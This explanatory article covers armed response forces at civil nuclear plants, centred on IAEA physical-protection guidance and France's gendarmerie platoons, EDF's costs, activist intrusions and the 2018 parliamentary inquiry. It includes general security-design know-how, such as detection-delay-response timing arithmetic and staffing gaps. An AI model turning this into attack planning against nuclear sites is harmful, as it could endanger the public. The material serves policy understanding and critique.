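# Armed guards, police and soldiers at civil nuclear plants outside the United States

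## What a response force is, and what international guidance asks of it

Civil nuclear sites include power stations, research reactors, fuel factories and stores for spent fuel. Most of the people who protect them check passes, watch camera screens and walk the fence. A smaller number, called the response force, carry weapons and train to fight. They have to stop attackers quickly, because people with rifles and explosives may need only minutes to steal nuclear material or wreck a safety system.

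States differ widely in whom they choose to serve in the response force. Canadian operators employ their own armed guards. Britain has a separate police force, the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, for its civil nuclear sites. France stations platoons of gendarmes, who are soldiers with police duties, at its power plants and charges the plant owner for them. Belgium has moved back and forth between soldiers and federal police.

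All four countries belong to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose recommendations come closest to a common standard. The agency first published them in 1972. *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13* (Lackner, 2025), a paper from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, traces the many revisions since then. The current text is *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), which practitioners call INFCIRC/225/Revision 5, after its document number, or just Revision 5. In 2018 the agency published a longer "implementing guide" on how to apply it, *Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (Nuclear Security Series No. 27-G).

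### Theft, sabotage and the layers of a plant

The IAEA's guidance addresses two crimes: theft (which it calls "unauthorized removal") by people who want to build a nuclear explosive, and sabotage that releases radiation.

How much theft matters depends on what a site holds. The IAEA sorts nuclear material into three categories by type and quantity. Category I, the most sensitive, starts at 2 kilograms of unirradiated plutonium or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Fresh fuel for an ordinary power reactor is uranium enriched to a few per cent, which puts it in Category III, and it would need much more enrichment before anyone could make a bomb from it. Spent fuel contains plutonium, but the assemblies are so radioactive that anyone who handled them without shielding would soon die. Planners used to count on this "self-protection", but radiation is less likely to deter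 a thief who does not expect to survive. The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2024), its plan for the next revision, lists concerns about self-protection among the reasons for writing the 2011 text.

At most power plants, sabotage is a larger worry than theft. Plants that load mixed-oxide fuel are an exception, because that fuel contains plutonium when it arrives. The IAEA distinguishes between direct and indirect sabotage. In direct sabotage, the attackers bring the energy, such as explosives that scatter radioactive material. In indirect sabotage, they use energy already in the plant. A reactor core keeps producing heat after shutdown, so attackers could damage it by disabling the cooling, without touching the core.

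To decide what needs protection, the operator works out how much radiation each target could release, assuming that the sabotage succeeds and that guards, fences and emergency measures do nothing to limit the harm. The state sets two thresholds, a lower one for "unacceptable" radiological consequences and an upper one for "high" consequences. Below the lower threshold there may be no specific protection requirements, though the operator should still lock up its safety equipment. Between the two, the state scales its requirements to the possible harm. Above the upper threshold, which is where nuclear power plants fall, the operator has to identify vital areas, the places holding equipment or radioactive material whose sabotage could have high consequences. Matching protection to possible harm in this way is called the graded approach.

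The result is a set of nested zones. The outermost is the limited access area, which covers the whole facility. Inside it is the protected area, which has a physical barrier around its perimeter. The protected area contains the vital areas, such as the rooms with reactor cooling equipment, and, at sites with Category I material, inner areas where the material is kept in a hardened room or enclosure. At each successive entry point, fewer people are allowed through and the checks are stricter. An intruder should need a different tool or skill to get past each barrier. Sensors should be right beside the barriers, so that an attacker who trips an alarm meets an obstacle immediately, while someone in the control post is still working out what the alarm means.

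The state sets the strength of attack an operator must prepare for in a design basis threat, which describes the attackers that a site's protection must be able to defeat. Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, credits the fourth revision of INFCIRC/225, completed in 1999, with introducing the idea. The description covers the attackers' knowledge of the site's defences, their skills, and their tools and weapons, and it should include insiders. States keep the details secret, so outsiders comparing countries can count the armed officers at a plant without knowing what attack those officers are expected to defeat.

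Regulators use the threat description in different ways. Under a performance-based approach, the operator receives the threat description and has to show that its protection would work against the attackers it describes. Under a prescriptive approach, the state lists the measures it wants and, as the IAEA notes, usually gives the operator no threat information. Many states combine the two approaches.

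### Guards and response forces in Revision 5

Revision 5 defines a guard as a person responsible for patrolling, monitoring, assessing, escorting people or transports, controlling access or providing an initial response. It defines response forces as people, on or off the site, who are armed, and who are equipped and trained to counter an attempted theft or an act of sabotage.

Only the definition of a response force includes the word "armed", so a guard may or may not carry a gun. The two terms describe tasks, and the same person can belong to both groups, as at a plant where the operator's armed staff patrol the fence and also fight if the plant is attacked. An official statement that a plant has guards around the clock does not mean that anyone there could stop an armed group.

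Paragraphs 5.20 to 5.42 set out the agency's recommendations for power plants and other sites with potentially high consequences, covering layout first and then personnel. The agency recommends putting vital areas inside a protected area, keeping entrances few, searching people and vehicles, and building barriers that give responders time to act. Vehicle barriers should stand far enough out to stop the kind of vehicle in the design basis threat.

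The IAEA recommends that a plant have guards and response forces 24 hours a day, and that the guards patrol the protected area at random. The patrols' jobs include deterring attackers, spotting intruders, inspecting fences and sensors, and providing an initial response. The IAEA's implementing guide describes it as good practice to cover the whole perimeter several times a shift, at unpredictable times. Guards can also stand in for a broken sensor until it is repaired.

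The plant also needs a central alarm station that is staffed at all times. Staff there judge whether an alarm was caused by an intruder or something harmless, such as a fox. They also start the response and communicate with the guards, the response force and the plant's management. The station should be inside the protected area and strong enough to keep working under attack, with an uninterruptible power supply and more than one secure voice link to the response force. The IAEA would prefer the operators to come from the guards or the response force, since they must know the contingency plans. It also suggests a backup station in a separate place. Without one, attackers who disable the main station could prevent even a nearby response force from being called.

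Contingency plans set out who does what in an attack. Guards and response forces should regularly practise working together, and other plant staff should train to work with them. The state should ensure that responders know the site and understand radiation protection. This matters most when responders come from outside, because a police tactical team that has never been in a reactor building may not know which doors lead to the cooling pumps or which pipes it must avoid hitting.

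For power plants, the agency recommends regular performance tests that include the timely response of guards and response forces. It sets no interval for these tests, even though sabotage of a large reactor could contaminate a region, but national regulators are free to set one. For sites that hold Category I material, such as a plutonium store, paragraph 4.49 recommends that testing include appropriate exercises at least once a year, and gives force-on-force exercises as its example. In a force-on-force exercise, a trained team plays the attackers against the site's real guards and responders, usually with weapons that fire blanks or laser pulses.

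The recommendations do not specify who should employ the response force, and they set no minimum number of responders or maximum arrival time. They leave the choice of weapons to national law. Response forces can be based off site, so a plant with unarmed guards and armed police some distance away can fit the wording. Belgium protected its reactors this way before 2016. Such a plant must still have a force that can counter an attack effectively. Whether it does depends on the threat the state has chosen to plan for, the strength of the barriers and the distance to the police station.

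### Why states differ on who provides the force

The implementing guide covers who employs guards and responders in paragraphs 4.105 to 4.108. The employer differs between countries, which the IAEA attributes mostly to national law on who may use force and who may arrest suspects. Where the law reserves both powers to public officers, a power company cannot lawfully raise a force to fight attackers, so it depends on the state. Elsewhere the operator supplies both guards and responders, as its own staff or through contractors, and is fully responsible for their performance.

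The explanation is sound but incomplete. Law limits what an operator may do, but legislatures can change it, and several have done so specifically for nuclear guards. Cost, a country's policing habits and alarm after a terrorist attack also play a part. The guide does not discuss these factors, and it does not rank the models, such as gendarmes against company guards.

The IAEA guidance is more definite about coordination between the operator's own force and outside forces. Even an operator with its own armed responders may need the local or national police in a severe attack. The IAEA therefore wants the parties to write down their goals and how they will work together, so that the operator's plan matches those of the outside forces, and then to practise. At Category I and II sites and at high-consequence plants, the operator and the response force should cooperate fully in these exercises.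 A real emergency also raises small practical problems. Somebody must open the gate for the police, everyone has to know who is in command, and officers arriving in the dark need a way to tell plant guards from attackers.

Whoever provides the response force, it has to be able to interrupt and neutralize an attack. Interruption begins when the force learns of a possible attacker, and is complete only when enough trained and equipped responders have reached the right place in time to stop the attackers finishing. A patrol car at the main gate does not count if the attackers are already at a vital area on the far side of the site. The responders then neutralize the attackers by gaining control of them, or making them give up, before they reach their goal. The IAEA writes that, to do this reliably, the force needs to be superior in "numbers, equipment and/or training". The "and/or" gives states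 wide discretion, since a small team of highly trained officers and a large one of ordinary guards could both qualify.

The alarm station must first tell the response force accurately how many attackers there are, where they are, and what weapons and vehicles they have. The IAEA suggests measuring this step by the probability that the message gets through correctly and the time it takes.

### The race between attackers and responders

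These definitions lead to some simple arithmetic. The implementing guide draws it as two parallel timelines. On one, the attackers work their way towards the target and finish at a moment it labels T<sub>C</sub>. On the other, a sensor first picks them up at T<sub>0</sub>, staff assess the alarm and call the responders, and the responders interrupt the attack at T<sub>I</sub>. The defence works if T<sub>I</sub> falls before T<sub>C</sub>. In words:

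**assessment time + response time < task time left after detection**

The calculation excludes the time attackers spend before a sensor detects them, so a thick wall gives the defenders no extra time to respond if the attackers cut through it undetected.

At a hypothetical plant, an intruder needs 9 minutes to carry out an attack: 2 to get over the fence and across open ground, 3 to break into a building, 3 to force the door of a vital area and 1 to place explosives. The alarm station takes 1 minute to assess an alarm and pass it on. An armed team on the site then needs 4 minutes to reach the target in sufficient strength, while police from the nearest town need 20.

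| First alarm | Task time left | On-site team (1 + 4 = 5 min) | Police (1 + 20 = 21 min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the fence | 9 min | 4 min to spare | 12 min late |
| At the building wall | 7 min | 2 min to spare | 14 min late |
| At the vital area door | 4 min | 1 min late | 17 min late |

The police arrive too late in every case, however good they are. The on-site team arrives in time if the alarm goes off at the fence or the building wall, but a minute too late if the first warning comes from the vital area door. Spending money on better alarms deeper inside the building would therefore not help this team arrive in time.

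The plant could still rely on the police if it built stronger barriers. These would have to add more than 12 minutes of delay after the first alarm on every route to every vital area, since competent attackers will look for the weakest route. That may be realistic for a basement vault, but in an operating reactor building, thick doors and long detours can make the plant less safe because staff have to reach equipment quickly in an accident. The IAEA warns that staff may find ways around security measures that make it hard to do their jobs.

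Theft is slightly easier to stop than sabotage because a thief has to get out again with the material. The task time therefore includes the journey back to the fence, and responders can also succeed by sealing the exits. A saboteur's task ends when the charge goes off or the last pump stops. After that, it is up to the plant's engineers, who may still be able to cool the fuel and prevent or reduce a release.

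Arriving in time is only half of the problem, because the responders might lose the fight. Security engineers usually combine the two parts in one formula:

**system effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralization**

If the fence sensors at the invented plant catch 90 per cent of intruders and the building sensors catch 80 per cent of those the fence missed, the chance of an alarm in time is 1 − (0.1 × 0.2), or 0.98. If the call goes through and the team reaches the right place on time in 95 per cent of cases, the probability of interruption is about 0.93. If the team then has an 80 per cent chance of winning, the system works about 74 times in 100. With half as many responders, who arrive just as quickly but win only 30 per cent of the fights, it works 28 times in 100. The police have almost no chance of interrupting the intruders, so a system that relied on them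 would almost never work, however likely they were to win a fight.

The formula is useful for finding the weak link but much less trustworthy as a forecast. The probability of neutralization comes from computer simulations, expert judgement and exercises in which participants know they will not be killed, because real gunfights cannot be repeated to measure a failure rate, as sensor tests can. Attacks on nuclear plants are too rare to check the figure against experience. The formula also treats the quality of the fight as independent of how the responders arrive, but a team that arrives with ten seconds to spare, out of breath and through a doorway the attackers are watching, has worse odds than one already waiting behind cover.

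Some threats do not fit the model of a race between attackers and responders. The IAEA developed this design method against attackers from outside, and its implementing guide covers insiders separately. An employee with a valid pass crosses the barriers legally. Insiders can also spread their sabotage over weeks, in steps that each look like ordinary work, so there may be no single moment from which to time a response. Co-workers, process alarms and rules against working alone are more likely to catch such a person than an armed response team is. In a "stand-off" attack, the attacker fires or flies a weapon from beyond the fence, so responders have nobody inside to intercept. Operators have to protect against the kinds of stand-off attack that the state has included in the design basis threat. The suggested measures are more distance, screens that hide the target, tougher barriers and patrols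 outside the site.

### Why one post takes five people

An on-site team can reach attackers in time because it is always there, but staffing it around the clock is expensive. A post that must always be staffed, such as the one in the central alarm station, needs about five full-time employees. A year has 8,760 hours, while an employee on a 40-hour week has 2,080 working hours before absences and training. Leave, public holidays, sickness and training might take up about 380 of those, which leaves about 1,700 hours at the post, and 8,760 divided by 1,700 is 5.15.

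The same factor applies to armed responders. Keeping ten on duty around the clock requires 51 or 52 officers, not counting commanders, instructors and armourers. If the regulator adds two attackers to the design basis threat and the operator responds by adding two responders to each shift, the operator has to hire ten more people. The exact figure depends on national working hours and on the amount of training, which is high for armed officers and so raises the number.

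These figures help explain why governments and plant owners argue over who pays. Local police cost the plant little because they spend most of their time on other work, but in the example above they arrive 12 minutes too late. A permanent team arrives in time, but it costs fifty salaries a year at every site, for an attack that will probably never happen there. Concrete and steel barriers can replace some of those guards, and the owner pays for them mostly once, but they cannot neutralize attackers.

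### What binds states, and the revision under way

A state would not break international law merely by ignoring all of these recommendations, because the IAEA declares its security guidance non-binding. The guidance uses "should" for measures that, by international consensus, states need to take as written or in an equivalent form. The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025) repeats the underlying principle that responsibility for nuclear security within a state "rests entirely with that State". The IAEA's peer review teams visit only by invitation.

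The binding instrument is a treaty, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which was signed on 3 March 1980 and entered into force on 8 February 1987. The NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Security* (2026) reprints its text. The convention originally dealt mostly with material in international transport. An amendment, adopted in 2005 and in force since 2016, extended it to domestic use and storage and to the sabotage of nuclear facilities. Parties to the amended convention must run a physical protection regime and apply twelve fundamental principles "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". The principles include a graded approach, protection based on the state's current evaluation of the threat, defence in depth, and contingency plans that operators and authorities exercise. An annex on international transport requires close communication with "appropriate response forces"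 for Category I material. The treaty does not define the phrase, and it gives no more guidance than Revision 5 on how large a force should be or who should employ it.

INFCIRC/225 is more influential in practice than its non-binding status suggests. According to the IAEA, many states cite it in their own laws and regulations, and members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, use it as their test of "effective physical protection" when they sell certain nuclear material and technology. A country that wants to import a reactor may therefore agree by contract to follow the recommendations. Lackner also finds them in supply agreements and bilateral treaties, some of which commit the parties to all future revisions and others to a particular one. Many regulators still report, according to Lackner, that their states follow the spirit of the text but not every word, especially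 in the more advanced nuclear countries.

Revision 5 is now fifteen years old, and work on a successor is moving slowly. The IAEA's member states began a review in 2019. Their guidance committee recommended a limited revision in December 2020 but did not approve the formal plan until the end of 2024. Experts met to work on the text in April and May 2025, and states discussed the first draft that October at the IAEA's *Technical Meeting on the Revision of Top Tier Nuclear Security Series Publications* (2025). The World Nuclear Transport Institute's *Chair's report* (2025), summarising the committee's mid-2025 session, placed the project at the drafting stage, step 5 of the IAEA's procedure. Under the IAEA's timetable, drafting lasts until February 2027, member states comment between July and October of that year, and Revision 6 appears in the second quarter of 2029.

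The IAEA wants to clarify definitions in its guidance, make the terminology consistent and add limited text on subjects such as computer security, insiders, emerging threats and continuity during a pandemic or natural disaster. It plans to keep the structure and level of detail. Its list of changes does not cover who should employ response forces, how large they should be or how fast they should arrive.

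Outside experts disagree about whether this is too timid. Lackner defends restraint on the grounds that every member state has to agree to every change, laws and contracts rely on the existing wording, and a more ambitious text would take longer to reach national rules, perhaps so long that the next revision would overtake it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, would go further. Its *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) calls for formal programmes against insiders at national or site level, because nearly every theft or sabotage case with known details involved an insider. It also describes cheap drones that fly over the barriers, and armed conflicts in which states threaten nuclear plants, a danger it places outside the agency's traditional field. The timelines in the implementing guide assume a band of attackers whom a well-placed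 team could reach and defeat. That assumption fails for an army, which no plausible number of plant guards could defeat.

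## France: gendarmerie platoons stationed at the plants and paid for by the operator

France's gendarme platoons prepare for the kind of attack these timelines are based on, by a group small enough for a team on the site to fight. Électricité de France (EDF), the state-owned utility that runs the plants, reimburses the government for the full cost of the platoons.

Two parliamentary reports describe the arrangement in some detail. Boisserie, who had help from the gendarmes and evidently admired them, covered the platoons in a review of the gendarmerie's budget, *Sécurités Gendarmerie nationale* (2014). *Commission d'enquête sur la sûreté et la sécurité des installations nucléaires* (Pompili 2018) reports the findings of a National Assembly inquiry whose members heard 83 witnesses under oath and were less reassured than Boisserie.

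### From the nuclear units of 1980 to the PSPG

The gendarmerie created its first units for nuclear plants in 1980, modelled on the patrol and intervention platoons that support its rural brigades. Greenpeace activists broke into nuclear sites in 2007, and Pompili attributes the replacement of those units to the weaknesses the break-ins exposed. Each new unit, called a *peloton spécialisé de protection de la gendarmerie* (PSPG), trains for counter-terrorism and protects one site.

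The twenty new platoons arrived in four waves. Eight sites received one in 2009, including Gravelines, the largest plant, with six reactors. Eight more followed in 2010 and two in 2011, and the last two platoons were operational by 1 January 2013. Nineteen were at power plants and one was at Creys-Malville, a closed fast reactor that EDF is dismantling. The gendarmerie added 122 people in 2013, which brought the total to 882, or between 40 and 50 at most sites. By 2018 the total was 1,024.

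The sites vary much more in size than in their number of gendarmes. Boisserie lists 35 hectares for Tricastin and 415 for Cattenom.

The Ministère de la Défense (2010) ordered the creation of the platoon at Saint-Laurent-des-Eaux, on the Loire, and specified that its members would act as judicial police. The gendarmes who would fight an attacker can therefore also arrest a trespasser and collect evidence for the prosecutor.

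Instructors from the GIGN, the gendarmerie's national counter-terrorism and hostage-rescue unit, train each new platoon as a group inside the plant it will defend, and return every two years for a refresher course. Some platoon members specialise in explosives, in observation and precision shooting from high points, or in handling boats, since French plants stand on rivers or the coast. EDF teaches the platoons radiation protection and how to work safely around industrial machinery.

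### Two superiors for one platoon

Each platoon is part of the gendarmerie group of its *département* (one of the hundred or so districts of France), and the group's commander is its military superior. Its daily work is under what Boisserie calls the "functional authority" of the plant director.

The platoon commander advises the plant director on security and deals every day with EDF's head of site protection and with the manager of the private security firm at the gate. One gendarmerie officer also works at EDF's head office alongside the company's security director, and another works in the division that runs the reactors.

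In an attack, the director no longer commands the gendarmes. The prefect, who represents the central government in the *département*, has overall authority, and the commander of the gendarmerie group directs all the gendarmes in and around the site. This avoids the most obvious danger of a force that a company pays for, that a manager worried about lost production might give orders in a gunfight. It also means that command changes hands during an attack, so the people involved need to have practised the handover.

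EDF and the gendarmerie set the terms in a contract, which they revised on 6 November 2013. One part, the administrative and financial agreement, covers money and conditions of employment. The other, a classified operational protocol, covers how the gendarmes would fight.

### What EDF pays

Under the financial agreement, EDF reimburses actual costs rather than paying a flat fee. The bill for 2013 was 74.7 million euros: 57.1 million for pay and pension contributions, 9.9 million for running costs, 3.8 million for equipment, and 3.9 million for subsidies to local authorities that built barracks for the platoons. A company with its own guards would not have to pay these subsidies.

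| | 2013 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Gendarmes | 882 | 1,024 |
| EDF's annual bill | €74.7 million | €88 million |
| Cost per gendarme | about €84,700 | about €85,900 |
| Cost per site | €3.7 million | €4.4 million |
| Average platoon | 44 | 51 |

EDF's bill rose by 18 per cent between the two reports while the number of gendarmes rose by 16 per cent, so most of the increase paid for extra gendarmes.

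More recent figures do not list EDF's payments separately. According to the state's accounts for 2025, published by the Assemblée nationale, the gendarmerie recovered 124.4 million euros for staff lent to outside bodies, "essentially" EDF, the central bank, the nuclear research agency CEA and the railway company SNCF. It received another 44.0 million for services to EDF, CEA, the waste agency ANDRA, the central bank and others. EDF's share must be less than the combined 168 million, but any current cost per gendarme would be a guess.

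The state owns EDF, so the refund moves money between two public bodies and mainly shifts the cost from taxpayers to electricity customers. Some French politicians object to the practice on principle. Panot (2022), a left-wing member of the National Assembly, questioned a 2018 agreement under which ANDRA was paying the gendarmerie tens of millions of euros, and called it unfortunate that the state could charge for its police at all. Her question lapsed when the parliament's term ended that June. Pompili, however, wanted nuclear companies to pay for more of the state's security work because she thought taxpayers should not subsidise firms in a competitive industry.

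### How the response is supposed to work

The French version of a design basis threat is a classified directive for the nuclear sector. Boisserie could not describe its contents, but he listed foreign attacks that the gendarmerie and other services had studied, among them the 2013 assault on the In Amenas gas plant in Algeria and the bombing of a French-owned uranium works in Niger the same year. The attackers had planned carefully, knew their targets well and expected to lose people. They came alone or in groups of up to forty, with heavy weapons and explosives.

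Pompili distinguishes three ways of defending a plant against such people. The first, which Germany chose, relies mainly on thick walls and doors around the reactor. The second, which Pompili attributes to China, Russia and the United States, resembles a castle. At least two watchtowers cover every point inside the defended perimeter, and guards may open fire as soon as they detect an intrusion. Boisserie considered it unthinkable for France to adopt American rules on firearms at such sites, which could result in the deaths of harmless trespassers.

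France chose to detect intruders early, slow them down and meet them near the target. A French plant has four nested zones, from the outside in: EDF's land, the industrial buildings, the vital zone and a still more restricted core. The designers assume that a clever attacker can get past any single barrier, and rely on the IAEA's timing inequality, which requires the gendarmes to reach the vital zone before the attacker.

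When an alarm goes off, the platoon takes up positions around the vital points. It is ordered to neutralize the attackers or at least pin them down. It alerts the GIGN immediately, before it knows how serious the attack is. Other gendarmes from the *département* may arrive next, and inside the fence they take orders from the platoon commander, who knows the buildings. Regional intervention units follow. In 2014 these were separate platoons, but they have since become branches of the GIGN, which has 14 of them, seven in mainland France, according to the Gendarmerie nationale's *Livret GN 2025* (2025). In a major attack the GIGN itself flies in, if necessary on military helicopters kept on permanent alert, and takes command of everyone inside the plant.

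The phrase "at a minimum" matters because attackers could outnumber the gendarmes on duty. An average platoon has 51 members, and staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, so roughly ten gendarmes are on duty at once. A group of forty attackers would outnumber them four to one. Ten people behind cover might still keep forty away from a reactor building for a while, which in the IAEA's terms would interrupt the attack without neutralizing the attackers. The plan works if the gendarmes can hold out until the regional units arrive, but outsiders cannot check how long that would take.

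The GIGN runs exercises at the plants, including large ones that involve every level from the platoon to the national unit. The energy ministry's security office organises its own protection exercise every 12 to 18 months, though Boisserie does not make clear whether each plant gets one that often. The IAEA sent peer reviewers to France in 2011, when they visited Gravelines, and again in March 2018, when nine experts called the national system "well established and robust".

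None of these checks is very independent. The GIGN trains the platoons, approves their specialised equipment and supervises their tactics, and it also grades them. The government invited the IAEA's experts. The energy ministry's exercises are a better check, because the platoons belong to a different ministry.

### The contractors at the gate

Gendarmes are a minority of the people who protect a French plant. EDF has its own security staff and hires private firms, whose unarmed employees check the people and vehicles coming in. Pompili's committee counted about 4,000 people in total, a quarter of them gendarmes, when it included the security staff of CEA and the fuel company Orano.

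In the IAEA's vocabulary, the contractors are guards and the gendarmes are the response force. This division keeps the more expensive gendarmes free of routine work such as checking badges, which does not require a soldier's training or subsidised housing in a barracks. The weakness is that an armed group driving at the main gate would first meet unarmed contractors, who could raise the alarm and perhaps close a barrier but would have to rely on the gendarmes to stop the attack.

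### The Greenpeace intrusions

No terrorist or saboteur had attacked a plant with a PSPG by the time Boisserie wrote. He counted 11 intrusions and three failed attempts by Greenpeace and other anti-nuclear activists since 2003, and 156 arrests since the platoons began work in 2009.

In 2011, between 40 and 60 people entered four power plants and the CEA's research centre at Cadarache at the same time. On 2 May 2012, a man on a powered paraglider dropped a smoke canister on a reactor building at Bugey and landed inside the plant, where gendarmes arrested him at once. At 5.02 a.m. on 15 July 2013, 29 Greenpeace activists crossed the defences at Tricastin, intending to hang banners between the reactor units and chain themselves to a travelling crane.

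The largest of these break-ins took place before dawn on 18 March 2014, when 55 people of 18 nationalities entered the Fessenheim plant, on the German border. Thirteen climbed onto roofs, including that of reactor 1, and some blocked the hatches to stop the police from following. The police response involved 290 gendarmes, several times the strength of any platoon. The courts gave the activists two-month suspended sentences and fines of 1,000 euros.

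Critics took these episodes as proof that the plants were badly protected, since people who could reach a reactor roof with banners could also reach it with explosives. Defenders of the system suggested to Pompili's committee that the activists got in only because they had telephoned first and the operators had held back their guards. Several defence and security officials contradicted this, telling the committee that Greenpeace telephoned only once its people were on the site.

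According to the gendarmerie, as Boisserie reports it, a platoon treats every intrusion as a terrorist attack, so it gathers at the vital points and stays there. It goes out to arrest the intruders only when it knows that they are not terrorists and that nothing vital is at risk, which can take "several long minutes". A television crew outside the fence can therefore film activists walking around unopposed while the gendarmes guard the vital points, as they are meant to. Dominique Minière, EDF's head of nuclear and thermal production, and Claire Landais, who headed the government's defence and security secretariat, gave the committee the same explanation in 2018.

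This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody stopped the activists at the fence. Designers who rely on delay expect some intruders to get over the fence. If the gendarmes chased the first intruders they saw, a few decoys posing as protesters could easily draw them away from the reactor.

This explanation is less convincing for Tricastin and Fessenheim, where people got well beyond the fence. Whether the roof of a reactor building is close enough to anything vital depends on the thickness of the concrete, what lies beneath it, and whether gendarmes already held the doors below. They may well have, but the evidence would be in the gendarmerie's records of who stood where and when, and the public has only the gendarmerie's word for it.

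The interior ministry also admitted to the committee that activist intrusions might "slow down" the gendarmes' decisions in a real attack, especially if terrorists imitated the activists' approach. This fits poorly with the official account that the platoons treat every intruder as a terrorist until they know otherwise. If they did, attackers should gain nothing by posing as activists. Presumably the gendarmes do hesitate, as most people would before shooting someone who might be a protester.

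Boisserie himself proposed tougher punishment. He admitted that prison sentences would not deter a terrorist, but argued that fewer protests would mean fewer confusing situations and fewer chances for a dangerous person to join peaceful protesters. Parliament agreed, and a law of 2 June 2015 set penalties for intrusion of one to seven years in prison and fines of 15,000 to 100,000 euros, depending on whether the trespassers acted in a group, did damage or carried weapons.

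Boisserie also wanted EDF to spend more on fences, barriers and other fixed protection, at an estimated cost of 500 to 800 million euros, or seven to eleven times the gendarmes' bill for 2013. EDF had been putting the work off, arguing that better barriers were not worth the money while the courts punished intruders so lightly.

### What the 2018 inquiry found

Pompili's committee was more worried about the number of gendarmes on site, which it found was "very small" at some hours of the day or night. Yannick Rousselet of Greenpeace France had told the committee that shifts, holidays, sick leave and exercises left too few gendarmes in a platoon to deal with every kind of attack. Minière replied that EDF and the state set the number on duty according to how many potential targets each plant had.

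The committee recommended a minimum of four gendarmes per reactor at all times. A plant with two reactors would have at least eight, and Gravelines, with six, would have at least 24. The rule is closer to EDF's principle than it seems from the argument, because each additional reactor has its own pumps, control systems and fuel pool to defend.

The rule would have affected some plants much more than others. At about 5.15 people per post, keeping eight gendarmes on duty takes a platoon of 41, which the average platoon already exceeded. Keeping 16 on duty takes 82, and the 24 at Gravelines take 124. For the 58 reactors France then had, the rule would have required 232 posts and about 1,195 gendarmes. The actual total was 1,024, including some at Creys-Malville, which has no working reactor. France would have needed at least 170 more, for about 15 million euros a year at the 2018 cost. Both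 figures would be somewhat lower if gendarmes worked more than 40 hours a week.

It is hard to tell whether the government adopted the minimum, because the document that governs how the platoons operate is classified and the 2025 accounts do not separate them from other gendarmes on loan. Secrecy has a security purpose, since attackers could use a published minimum to work out how many people they would need. But it also makes it hard for the Assembly to find out whether the government followed its advice.

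The committee also found problems that more gendarmes could not fix. EDF built most of its reactors long before anyone planned for large terrorist attacks, and some portable weapons can pierce one and a half metres of concrete. The committee wanted to know how thick the walls of the spent fuel pools were, but EDF cited defence secrecy and refused to hand over the plans. Orano, whose pools at La Hague hold far more radioactive material, showed the members its plans.

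The committee also struggled to find out who had the authority to order thicker walls. The nuclear safety regulator, ASN, dealt with accidents, and various state security offices dealt with attackers, but several witnesses thought neither covered how well buildings could withstand an attack. The committee recommended giving ASN the power to impose such measures and punish operators who ignored them. Opponents objected that an independent regulator should not supervise the state's own security services. The committee pointed out that Belgium, Germany and the United States already had a single regulator for both safety and security.

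### Company guards at CEA and Orano

EDF's arrangement does not cover CEA, which runs research centres, or Orano (called Areva until 2018), which makes and reprocesses fuel. Both have traditionally employed their own armed guards in what they call local security units. For outside help they rely on the RAID, the tactical unit of the national police, while EDF's plants rely on the GIGN.

Soldiers guard EDF's power stations, while the armed guards inside the fence at La Hague work for Orano. The risk of theft might suggest the opposite arrangement. Fresh fuel at most EDF plants is of little use to a bomb-maker, but Orano separates plutonium from spent fuel at La Hague, which makes it one of the places in Europe where theft matters most.

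The IAEA explains that national law decides who may provide a response force. French law evidently allows a nuclear company to arm its employees under some conditions, so it did not force EDF to rely on gendarmes. EDF and the state chose that arrangement after Greenpeace had embarrassed them both. Boisserie mentions the company units without giving the legal basis for their weapons. That basis matters because an employee, unlike a gendarme, needs specific permission to carry a gun and has no general police powers to rely on after using it.

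Greenpeace's record does not help to decide which model is better. Its activists have entered sites belonging to EDF, CEA, Orano and ANDRA alike.

CEA sites may be moving towards the same arrangement as the power plants. Pompili reported in 2018 that the gendarmerie had begun to station PSPG platoons at some CEA sites, and in 2025 CEA was among the bodies reimbursing the state for gendarmes. The reports do not explain why CEA wanted them.

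### CoSSeN and the screening of staff

A platoon guarding a reactor offers little protection against someone who works there. In May 2018 EDF discovered that a thief had taken 150 padlocks at Flamanville, where it was building a new reactor. The padlocks came from cabinets that held computer equipment for the control systems. The thief did not disturb the equipment, but either had a pass or knew someone who did.

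Since 2016 the screening of such people has gone through one office, the *Commandement spécialisé pour la sécurité nucléaire*, or CoSSeN. Three ministries had asked General Pierre-Yves Cormier to design it in May 2015, after the series of intrusions. Theatrum Belli's *Le Commandement spécialisé pour la sécurité nucléaire (CoSSeN) fête ses 5 ans* describes it as a joint unit attached to the gendarmerie and based in an old fort at Charenton, on the edge of Paris. Under the decree on its duties, which the industrial risk institute Ineris reproduces, CoSSeN also collects and analyses intelligence on nuclear security and passes it on to those who need it.

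Before anyone starts work in a sensitive part of a nuclear site, the operator asks CoSSeN to check them. Its staff search nine government files, including those on criminal records, wanted persons and people suspected of terrorist radicalisation, and send back an opinion. The operator makes the final decision on access, so it can in principle admit someone against CoSSeN's advice.

In one eight-month period, CoSSeN completed 125,000 checks and gave 753 unfavourable opinions, or 0.6 per cent. Most concerned regular drug use, followed by aggravated theft, fraud and serious violence. Fifteen concerned radicalisation. Orano reported a similar rate, with around 100 refusals from 16,000 requests in a year. EDF had meanwhile started having its own employees checked every year instead of every three.

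These figures show that the system finds people with a record, but they cannot measure how many dangerous people it misses. Someone with no history in any of the nine files will pass. Foreign workers are a particular difficulty, as Pompili notes, and so are long chains of subcontractors.

CoSSeN's budget in 2018 was about 4.5 million euros, a twentieth of what EDF paid for gendarmes. It had filled only 64 of its 77 planned posts because two ministries each expected the other to pay for the rest. Pompili's committee recommended filling the posts and charging the operators for the whole office. In 2025 its staff were still on the gendarmerie's payroll, and the published accounts do not show whether the operators reimburse the cost.

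### Drones

In the autumn of 2014 someone flew drones over a series of French nuclear plants. Four years later the authorities had not clearly identified the pilots, and there seem to have been more flights in the spring of 2018. A small drone can photograph the defences, drop explosives or deliver a weapon to an accomplice inside the fence. Platoons that take up positions around the vital points can do little to prevent any of this.

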